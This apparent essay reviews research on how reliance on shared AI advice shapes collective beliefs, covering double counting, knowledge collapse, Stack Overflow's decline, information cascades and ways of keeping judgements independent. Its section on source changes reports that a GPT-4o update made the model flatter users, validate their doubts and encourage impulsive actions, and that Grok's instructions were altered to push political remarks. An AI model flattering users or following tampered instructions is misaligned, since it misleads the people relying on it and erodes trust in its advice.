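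The proof depends on the global AI giving each group the same weight on every question. It would not apply to a large model that relied more on doctors for medical questions and on engineers for questions about bridges. The result is therefore a stronger argument for matching sources to questions than against large models in general.

### Counting the same evidence again

In the averaging theory, evidence arrives only once, so we would expect mistakes to last. Qiu and colleagues assume instead that everyone keeps getting new evidence. This should eventually correct any mistake, but a population can still lock in a false belief.

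In their theory, one AI advises *N* − 1 users who are all estimating the same number. Each user makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. A belief's strength is one divided by its variance, so the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up. The AI multiplies the strength of each user's belief by λ1, its trust in users, and adds the results. Each user then multiplies the strength of the AI's belief by λ2 and adds it to the strength of their own measurements. Neither side subtracts what it earlier passed to the other.

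These λs measure trust and are unrelated to the adoption rate λ in the cascade model. A listener with a trust of 1 takes a belief at face value, and a listener with a trust of 0.1 treats it as a tenth as strong as claimed.

To see how the loop works, suppose each of 100 users has one unit of evidence. The AI adds these up to 100λ1 units, and each user gets back 100λ1λ2. So each round trip multiplies the repeated evidence by (*N* − 1)λ1λ2. If trust is the same in both directions, the results for 100 users are:

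| Trust in each direction | Multiplier per round trip | What one unit has become after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | almost nothing |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 unit |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 units |
| 0.20 | 4 | about a million units |

When the multiplier is above 1, repeated evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount in each round. The new evidence soon becomes negligible by comparison, and beliefs settle near wherever the early measurements happened to put them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of their settling exactly on the truth is then zero. At a multiplier of 1 or less, people do reach the truth in the long run. (The printed theorem refers to people's private estimates, which always converge on the truth, but the proof concerns the beliefs they form with the AI's help.)

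"False" here only means not exactly right. The belief could still settle very close to the truth, so the theorem is better evidence of unjustified certainty than of large errors.

The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. With a million users, lock-in would occur if users' trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each user were both just over 0.001. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. A poll of five million people, for example, may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave 100 users combined only the weight of one user, lock-in would require each user to trust the AI more than their own measurements. The danger in large groups therefore arises when the AI treats each user's opinion as independent evidence.

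### Would anyone notice?

The theory assumes that users treat the AI as an independent source and that the AI treats its users the same way. This exaggerates how people behave, but not absurdly. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the median participant corrected only about a third of the double counting. Suppose people and the AI together removed a third of the repeated evidence on each round trip. At a trust of 0.2, the multiplier would fall from 4 to about 2.7, still well above the threshold. At a trust of 0.11, it would fall from 1.21 to 0.8, which would prevent lock-in.

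The AI could also break the loop by itself if it learned only from users' measurements, not from the beliefs it had helped them form. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether language models can learn to tell new evidence from repetition. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, sets of reports about a yes-or-no question. The prompts stated which reports contained a new observation and which relayed an old one.

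Model versions trained only on examples with the correct probabilities still shifted their answers by about 1 on the log-odds scale after eight relays of old evidence, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 73 percent. Other versions were also trained to keep their answers steady when a report only relayed old evidence, which cut the shift by about 90 percent. Their errors in responding to new evidence also fell by more than 40 percent, so they had not simply become less responsive to all reports.

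So training can largely remove double counting, at least in a simple test. But these models had a full record of where each report came from. A homeowner's post in favour of firm A rarely mentions the chatbot that recommended it, and the homeowner may not remember how much the chatbot influenced the choice.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, as the users. The copies held opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another instance of the same model that could see the group's opinions. On all four topics, the simulated users converged on a position near one end of the range.

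This simulation is weak evidence about people. The instructions described the authority as an expert, set how much the simulated users should trust it, and told them to take an unambiguous stance and avoid calling the issue complex. The users also received no new evidence. Convergence was almost inevitable under these conditions, and the ban on hedging may help explain why the group ended up near an extreme.

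Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 of these conversations, with 167,062 people over about a year. They sorted the ideas into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ideas. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, if the ideas in users' messages are identical, to 1, if they are unrelated. They concentrated on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

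The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over time. It fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose significantly among those who used GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all subjects, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that some of the increase with GPT-3.5-turbo may come from users discovering more things to do with the AI.

Their second test checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when the website replaced one version of a model with another. If new versions return users' own views to them, diversity should start to fall faster after each change. On the main measure, it did after all three. But for the last one, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant fall, and one of those four suggested an increase. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell with each new version, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

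These results are consistent with a loop but don't establish one. Users' messages show which subjects they raise, not what they believe about them, and two people who ask about the death penalty may hold opposite views. A new version can also change what people type for reasons unrelated to its training on users' views, such as longer answers or more refusals. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

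### When good advice replaces the search for evidence

In both theories so far, people have evidence but combine it badly. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider whether people would keep gathering evidence. Someone who tracks down a rare software bug fixes their own program and may also post an explanation that helps thousands of others. The fix is the main reward for the work, so if an AI provides the fix, nobody does the work or writes the explanation.

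In this theory, good decisions need both general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge about one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. Effort produces both, but people make an effort only to gain the specific knowledge, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit them noticeably. The AI gives advice about the specific situation, so the more accurate its advice is, the less reason people have to make an effort, and the less they add to general knowledge.

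General knowledge also goes out of date. Let *X* be the community's stock of it, measured as one divided by the variance of its best estimate. If people contribute *C* in one period and changes in the world add uncertainty *d*, the next period's stock *X*′ is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *d*

With contributions of 1 and *d* equal to 0.05, a stock of 4 stays constant, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If contributions fall by half, the stock shrinks to 2.9. In this theory, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge to interpret it, so a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding and contributions fall further.

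Whether this ends in knowledge collapse, with the stock of general knowledge at zero, depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. When the stock, *X*, is near zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², and the effort people choose is proportional to *X* to the power of half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock disappears. A larger stock can last, but only while the AI's accuracy is below a critical level. Above that level, the stock always falls to zero in the long run.

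If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge survives at any finite level of accuracy, but it still declines as the AI improves. In both cases, long-run welfare is highest at a limited level of accuracy. Each person benefits from taking the advice, given what everyone else knows, but the next generation inherits less general knowledge.

In a cascade, the neighbours never learn of the cousin's trouble with firm A. In this theory, nobody would even have asked the cousin.

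### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer questions, is the best-known test of the first part of this theory. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the monthly number of new questions:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
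| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had already fallen by 47 percent before ChatGPT could have affected it, so ChatGPT is not responsible for the whole decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to isolate its contribution. Kallel and El Louadi report that the study found activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after the launch, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access was restricted.

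The decline in questions matters because it includes advanced ones, not only those that the site had already answered. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before generative AI to about 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from about 13 to 58 percent. But the total fell so much that the number of advanced questions fell too. Applied to the monthly totals for November 2022 and December 2025, these shares imply a drop from roughly 14,000 advanced questions a month to 2,400, or 83 percent.

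Studies differ on who stopped contributing. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced ones stayed active. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The two findings may reflect different periods or measures. If the second is right, the site is losing the people best able to answer the hard questions that remain.

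The pattern isn't universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly. After ChatGPT's launch, their monthly posts rose 5.1 percent relative to other communities. The increase was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. Larger changes came only after the main study period, so this evidence concerns ChatGPT's early effects.

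Fewer public questions also don't necessarily mean less knowledge. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior Stack Overflow executive argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance. The company has an obvious interest in this view, but Kallel and El Louadi similarly suggest that programmers may still be solving the same problems in private chats and internal company documents.

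If programmers discuss a problem in private chats with an AI instead of in public posts, the AI's developer may still be able to learn from the discussion, but other programmers can't read it. The chats also mix what the user discovered with what the AI suggested. A private chat that replaces a public post can therefore reduce the supply of independent evidence, even if it contains a working solution.

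### Objections to knowledge collapse

The theory's basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a clear counterexample. They add that AI can also help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that others can use.

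Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly anticipate this objection. In an extension, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in each period, so the stock never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But if the progress that makes advice more accurate also makes AI better at discovery, AI's contribution will grow. It could grow by more than human contributions fall, which would reverse the theory's pessimistic conclusion. I think this objection is strong in fields where AI already makes discoveries that people can check. It is weaker for local facts, such as a solar installer's reliability, which somebody has to observe.

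Human experts could have the same stabilising effect. The theory assumes that everyone is alike and that nobody has the job of producing general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins compares the experts it leaves out to grandmothers, who draw on decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Teachers, researchers and senior engineers likewise pass on knowledge for reasons that a chatbot's advice does not remove. In the numerical example above, a steady contribution of 0.05 from experts, a twentieth of the original amount, would keep the stock at about 1, or a quarter of its original level, even if everyone else stopped contributing. This would prevent a complete collapse but not a decline, and only if the experts stayed.

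Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort that separates decline from collapse. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary greatly between fields. Doctors have licences, reputations and legal duties to protect, so they may keep learning when an AI already gives good answers, while someone fixing a spreadsheet has no such reason to. The researchers propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, but warn that a fall in public posts would not measure the elasticity. People who make less effort on one problem may use the time to solve harder ones and share the results.

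Their other objections seem weaker. They note that people have worried about new tools for thinking at least since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that societies adapted each time. But they concede that AI differs from writing because it can replace the reasoning as well as store the result. They also object that the theory treats kinds of knowledge as fixed, even though new tools create new skills. That is true, but skill at using AI does not replace a missing fact about the world.

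### Where the theories conflict

| | Averaging | Double counting | Lost incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evidence arrives | Only at the start | In every round, without effort | Only if people make an effort |
| How people use the AI | They give it a fixed weight | They treat it as independent | They weigh it correctly |
| Long-run danger | Some people's evidence counts too much | People become certain of a false belief | General knowledge shrinks or disappears |
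| Effect of slower retraining | Makes reliable improvement possible | Delays lock-in | Not part of the theory |

The theories seem to disagree about whether pooling everyone's knowledge is good. In the averaging theory, a single global AI does worse than local ones on at least one question, while in the theory of lost incentives, wider pooling always makes people better off. The results differ because the pool in the averaging theory contains opinions the AI has already influenced, including those of people who know nothing about the question, while the pool in the theory of lost incentives contains people's own discoveries about something that affects everyone. Pooling therefore seems safest when the sources are informed and have not all consulted the same model.

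The disagreement about retraining speed is harder to resolve. In the averaging theory, slow retraining protects the original evidence, but in the double-counting theory it only postpones lock-in, because each round trip still multiplies the repeated evidence by the same amount. New evidence can slow lock-in but not stop it. To prevent it, people or the AI would have to give less weight to what they learn from the other, or subtract the repeated evidence.

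The theories also predict different observable results. If people double count, they should become more certain without learning anything new, even if they publish as much as before. If they lose the incentive to investigate, the theory predicts that they will publish fewer discoveries of their own but still know how uncertain they are. The decline of Stack Overflow fits the second prediction better, but a count of questions can't show how certain programmers are of the answers they now get in private.

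## How easily does a belief built on one source collapse?

In theory, an information cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence that one public report can end it. A belief that rests on a trusted AI model is harder to dislodge with outside evidence, but the developer can reverse the advice behind it for everyone at once by changing the model. Experiments only partly support the theory, since people often break new cascades but rarely break long ones, even when they have good evidence against them.

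### One report against a whole street

On the street of ten houses without the chatbot, the first two owners choose firm A, each on a private signal of precision 0.7, and the other eight follow. The ten boards justify a belief in A of only 0.845, the same as the first two. The local newspaper then investigates both firms and favours B, and everyone knows that its reports are right 75 percent of the time. The odds for A drop from 5.4 to 1.8, which is a belief of about 0.64. An owner whose private signal favours B now thinks there is a 56 percent chance that B is the better firm, and chooses it. The cascade ends because choices reveal private evidence again.

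Any public report more reliable than a single private signal would have ended the cascade, no matter how many boards there were. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why popular practices can vanish suddenly. One example is the rise and fall of surgical fads among doctors who relied on what their colleagues were doing.

Suppose instead that the belief in A rests on the answer of an AI that everyone trusts to be right 90 percent of the time. The same newspaper report lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0.75. An owner with a private signal for B still gives A a 56 percent chance, so the cascade survives. The more people trust the AI, the more evidence it takes to end the cascade:

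| What the belief in A rests on | Belief in A | Precision that one contrary report must exceed | Contrary reports needed at precision 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private signals of precision 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 1 |
| An AI trusted at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 2 |
| An AI trusted at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 2 |
| An AI trusted at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4 |

This resistance is reasonable if the AI deserves the trust. But the table depends on how accurate people think the AI is, which may differ from its actual accuracy on the question at hand. If the AI is right only 70 percent of the time about local installers, the newspaper report should lower the belief in A to 0.44, but owners who think the AI is right 90 percent of the time will still have a belief of 0.75.

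Correlation neglect also makes a belief harder to dislodge. An owner who counts the ten boards as ten independent signals gets odds of about 4,800 to one for A. This owner would need seven newspaper reports before acting on a private signal for B.

### Breaking cascades in the laboratory

In the theory, a cascade is as fragile after a hundred followers as after one. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, using lines of 20 or 40 students instead of the six in Anderson and Holt's experiment. The students played the same urn game, with private draws that were right either five-ninths or two-thirds of the time.

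According to the theory, nearly every line should have fallen into a cascade that lasted to the end. In an early version of the paper, Goeree and colleagues report that this happened in only 17 of the 206 lines of twenty students and 8 of the 116 lines of forty. When draws were right two-thirds of the time, a line of forty averaged 3.7 cascades, each about eight choices long. Of the students who broke a cascade, 84 percent had a private draw against it, so the others could learn something from their choices.

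When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in just over 21 percent of cases, while a broken right cascade was followed by a wrong one in under 6 percent. Over many breaks, this difference tends to move a line of people towards the truth. But the self-correction in the paper's title is slow, because nearly four out of five broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong urn.

Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, less often when they have more to lose, and that everyone knows this. Each choice to follow the cascade then provides a little evidence, because someone whose private draw contradicted the cascade might have gone against it. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, students went against a cascade a little over 25 percent of the time when their draw contradicted it, and nearly 5 percent of the time when their draw supported it. At these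 rates, each further choice to follow multiplies the odds by about 1.08, so nine such choices provide about as much evidence as one private draw. A long cascade should therefore be somewhat harder to break than a short one.

Cascades also lasted longer when private evidence was more precise. They survived to the end in 5 of 172 lines at a precision of five-ninths and in 20 of 150 at two-thirds. In one extra session at three-quarters, they survived in 28 of 30. A single session is weak evidence, but it suggests that cascades among people with fairly reliable information could last much longer than the main results imply.

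Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, tested whether better-informed people would break a cascade. Students in Strasbourg guessed in public, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. A second group saw those guesses and had signals that were right 80 percent of the time, which in theory they should always follow. When their signal contradicted a cascade, they followed the signal only a third of the time, and only 15 percent of the time after five or more identical guesses. They also became more confident in the crowd's choice with each identical guess.

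In a test closer to the newspaper report, Anderson and Holt drew one or two extra balls in public after the fourth guess. According to Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, cascades collapsed in only 5 of the 13 cases in which participants had several draws that contradicted the crowd.

Some of the growing confidence might be justified, because followers' choices can carry a little evidence. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, tested this against people's actual choices and found that a run of guesses never contained more evidence than two private signals of medium quality. Participants with signals of precision 0.86 should therefore always have followed their own signal. Yet the average participant sided with the majority once it led by four guesses, and participants with these strong signals would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses.

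In follow-up experiments, excessive herding was stronger when participants knew that the public guesses came from computers following the best strategy than when they came from other people. March and Ziegelmeyer classed 44 percent of participants as conformists when the guesses came from computers and 34 percent when they came from people. Doubt about how well others reason seems to protect people from following them too far. An AI with a reputation for reasoning well might weaken that protection, although the computers in these experiments only followed a fixed rule.

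The experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Most of the cascades that Goeree and colleagues saw break were short, and when each private draw was correct two-thirds of the time, fewer than 10 percent of cascades collapsed after a dozen identical guesses. A shared belief therefore seems fragile at first and becomes more stable as more people visibly hold it.

In all these experiments, however, each person had their own signal, so somebody usually had evidence against a wrong cascade. The self-correction that van de Rijt describes also depends on people with contrary evidence, because each one who resists the popular choice gives others a reason to resist it. If everyone's main evidence is the same AI answer, nobody has a contrary signal until that answer changes, when everyone who asks again receives one.

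### When the source itself changes

Suppose the AI that everyone trusts at 0.9 gets an update and now recommends firm B. If people treat the new answer as replacing the old one, their belief in A falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For newspaper reports to have the same effect, everyone would have to read four independent ones. If people instead consider the two versions equally reliable, their belief falls to 0.5. Either way, the change affects only those who ask again or hear about it. The ten boards stay up, and the next owner may still follow them.

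OpenAI changed the advice ChatGPT gave when it updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The update made the model much more flattering and led it to validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

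OpenAI's tests had missed the model's flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. One likely cause of the flattery was that the company had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Asking users whether they like an answer is therefore a poor way to detect flattery.

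The update made one kind of error more common in many conversations at once. It did not switch everyone from one answer to another, because a flattering model gives different people different answers. OpenAI drew attention to "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The remarks stopped within a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*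 (2025) reports that xAI said the change had bypassed the company's normal review. According to The Decoder (2025), Grok's instructions later appeared on GitHub.

In February, an xAI employee had also told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that the company reversed this after users spotted it in the instructions. In July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed.

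People noticed the February change because they could read the instructions, and the May change because the answers were so obviously out of place. A slight shift in the answers to one relevant question would be much harder to spot, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often developers change the answers their users get.

There is little evidence on how these changes affected people's beliefs, and OpenAI's two accounts do not measure the effect. The nearest evidence comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of AI fact-checking on social media. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which model had done the checking, their responses divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity, a rival AI service. So a new verdict from an AI can change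 beliefs, though perhaps less among people who distrust the company behind it.

People may keep the beliefs they formed from a model's advice even after its earlier advice is restored. In the experiment with X's feeds described earlier, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on. Similarly, someone who quit a job with encouragement from the flattering GPT-4o would have gained little when OpenAI withdrew that version three days later.

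### Advice that favours the present

AI advice may also favour whatever people are already doing. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with more than 7,500 questions and nearly 55,000 prompts, on subjects such as cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70 percent of the time if the plan was already in place and 34 percent if it was new.

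If the questions presented the same plans in both ways, then in at least 36 percent of cases the model would support a plan that already exists but reject the same plan as a new idea. In those cases, its advice favors the status quo, so it could advise two towns with opposite policies to keep the ones they have.

Some preference for existing plans is sensible, because they were presumably adopted for a reason and changing them has drawbacks. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, says that favouring the status quo might be good for proven medical advice. But the models' advice on electric cars lagged behind even the status quo, since they recommended them less often than people in the same country were already buying them. The study covers only climate-related advice, and the tendency may be weaker on other topics.

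Other research summarised by PsyPost found that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. That tendency alone can't explain the Waterloo result, since keeping an existing plan required a "yes".

AI advice can also help people let go of a bad decision. Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of four common biases among 3,793 British and American adults. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The trial found that AI advice can reduce biases, but the effect depends on the bias and on how the AI presents its advice.

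A shared source can also entrench a belief by replacing the people who would have corrected it. On X, users write and rate corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. In a working paper described by the publication Indicator, Zhou and Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Other changes at X could have contributed. If Grok did replace some notes, its replies were not obviously more reliable. In a sample of 100 posts, its public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent.

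### When everyone reads the evidence in the same way

In the cases so far, contrary evidence has always weakened a belief, even when it was not strong enough to overturn it. It may not do so if people share a mistaken idea of what the evidence means. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who exchange both their conclusions and their interpretations of the evidence, meaning what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. Its running example is a town deciding whether a vaccine works.

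Suppose 80 percent of the town has had the vaccine, and half of the severe cases in hospital are vaccinated people. If the vaccine did nothing, 80 percent of severe cases would be vaccinated, so it prevents about three-quarters of severe cases among the vaccinated. But some residents wrongly expect a working vaccine to leave only 10 percent of severe cases vaccinated. For them, each vaccinated patient is 8 to 1 evidence that the vaccine fails (0.8/0.1), and each unvaccinated patient is only 4.5 to 1 evidence that it works (0.9/0.2). After five cases of each kind, they conclude that the vaccine fails, with odds of about 18 to 1. Residents who correctly expect half of the cases to be vaccinated conclude from the same ten patients that it works, with odds of about 9 to 1.

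In the model, people's readings converge on an average weighted by each person's influence. Everyone then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the data under that shared reading. With these numbers, the whole town ends up wrong if the demanding residents have more than about 63 percent of the influence over readings, and right if they have less. An influential person can therefore lead everyone to the right or wrong conclusion, depending on whether that person's reading is accurate.

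A group's influence over how others read evidence can differ from its influence over what they conclude. Suppose the demanding residents have only 20 percent of the influence over conclusions, but 70 percent of the influence over readings because their explanations spread widely. If people shared only their conclusions, the town would learn that the vaccine works. If they also shared their readings, each new batch of hospital data would bring the town closer to certainty that the vaccine fails. A chatbot that explains to millions of people what the evidence means could have this kind of influence, even over those who reject its conclusions.

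Such errors are permanent in the model because people never check their readings against the data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides made this assumption to isolate the effect of conversation. Real residents could compare infection rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, or ask a statistician, and some would discover the mistake. The result applies best to questions where few people know what the evidence should look like.

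### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

People in the laboratory became more confident as more of the others agreed. That is reasonable if the others judged independently, since ten independent judges of precision 0.7 who all agree are almost certainly right. But Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks just like a unanimously right one, and that shared errors make unanimously wrong panels more common. They cite earlier work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less convincing once we allow for a failure that affects everyone.

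Even a small chance of such a failure matters a lot. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten judges repeated one source that is no better than a coin toss on this question, and a 95 percent chance that they judged independently.

| How the ten judges divide | Chance the majority is right if they are certainly independent | Chance the majority is right with a 5% risk of one bad shared source |
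|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 99.98% | 67% |
| 9 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 3 | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Ten independent judges of this quality would rarely all agree, but ten people repeating one source always would, so unanimity raises the chance that they shared a source from 5 to 65 percent. This makes the unanimous answer less reliable than one independent judge's. A single dissenter rules out the shared source in this example, so a nine-to-one vote is much stronger evidence than a unanimous one. Even if the shared source were right 90 percent of the time, a unanimous answer would be right only 93 percent of the time, less often than the majority in a seven-to-three split.

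People seem to find it hard to account for this. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments published in 2026 in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

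## What would keep people's judgements independent?

The best-tested way to keep people's judgements independent of an AI is to collect them before anyone sees its answer. Asking several models helps less than people might expect, because models make many of the same mistakes. Labelling AI-assisted judgements would help only if observers knew how to use the labels. The proposal to limit how accurate AI advice may be has only theoretical support.

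### Judging before the advice arrives

Someone who writes down an answer before asking an AI keeps a record of what they thought without it. A manager can then combine the two judgements, as the INSEAD procedure does for numerical forecasts.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a simple method for making yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

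This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person has to work only when their vote matters. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

If two people who are each right 70 percent of the time judge independently, and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time casts a third vote, the majority is right 82.6 percent of the time, which is better than either a person or the AI alone. But if the AI is right more than 84.5 percent of the time, simply following it is more accurate than the vote. The cascade model has the same threshold, because in both cases the AI's answer has to outweigh two people who agree.

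Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

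The usual arrangement did worse mainly because people stuck to their first answer. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. People who saw the advice were better at resisting the AI's mistakes. They kept their right answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time. But the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, so siding with it more often helped the tree's results more than it hurt them.

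The method depends on people who can do the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51 percent of the time without help. When the AI also explained its advice on that task, the tree did worse than the usual arrangement in three comparisons. A weak second judge also left people worse off than ordinary AI advice did. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest giving that role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

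The researchers formed the pairs from answers people had already given, so the results can't show how staff would behave if they knew a colleague might settle the case. The tree also can't keep judgements independent if people have already asked the same model at home.

### One AI in every decision

The tree can improve each decision and still make many people's decisions more alike. Compared with people working alone, the tree was right 15.9 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 17.2 points less often when the AI was wrong. This widened the accuracy gap between the two situations by 33 points. Under the usual arrangement, the gap widened by only 11 points because people ignored so much of the advice.

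Suppose every owner on a very long street uses a tree with the same AI and two new people of precision 0.7. If the AI is right, 91 percent of owners choose the better firm. If it is wrong, only 49 percent do, because both people have to be right to outvote it. So most owners choose the wrong firm whenever the AI is wrong, although a simple majority of everyone's first judgements would almost always be right.

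A hospital that wants the best decision for one patient has good reason to use the tree. But someone who wants to know what a whole crowd thinks should count people's first judgements separately, then add the AI's vote once.

### Asking several models

People can also try to avoid depending on one AI by asking several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a date again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a small decision-tree program that was right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o turned the program's reasons into a short explanation.

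Three AIs were better than one on two of the tasks, raising accuracy from 70.6 to 73.7 percent for income and from 64 to 68 percent for dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, although a majority of five independent advisers of this quality would be right 83.7 percent of the time. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases for each task, so they were probably not independent. Tsuchiya and Baba also think people found close votes confusing.

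Agreement among the AIs strongly influenced people's answers. On the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was right kept it 60 percent of the time when two AIs gave the wrong answer and one dissented, but only 21 percent of the time when all three gave the wrong answer. In panels of five, a single dissenter also reduced conformity on two of the three tasks. A three-to-two split left people no more accurate than before the advice, and often less confident.

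The AIs in this experiment were much simpler than a chatbot, and participants had to predict outcomes they knew little about. In a further test, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style made no difference to accuracy. But the effect of unanimity is a reason for caution when consulting several models, since models that share a mistake will agree with each other.

### Good panels often look divided

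Disagreement between models is normal, though users might take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues show that even an ideal panel, the twenty accurate advisers described earlier, splits with at least two votes on each side 61 percent of the time.

With less accurate advisers, such splits can become at least as common as right majorities. This first happens with 14 advisers who are right 70 percent of the time, or 6 who are right 60 percent of the time. If advisers are right at least 80 percent of the time, it never happens, however large the panel.

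A user can still learn a lot from a divided panel by looking at the margin. If independent advisers are each right with probability *p* and the majority leads by *m* votes, the odds that the majority is right are

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]*ᵐ*

At a precision of 0.7, an eight-to-six vote therefore justifies 84.5 percent confidence, the same as a two-to-nil vote. Treating the eight-to-six vote as a failure discards useful evidence.

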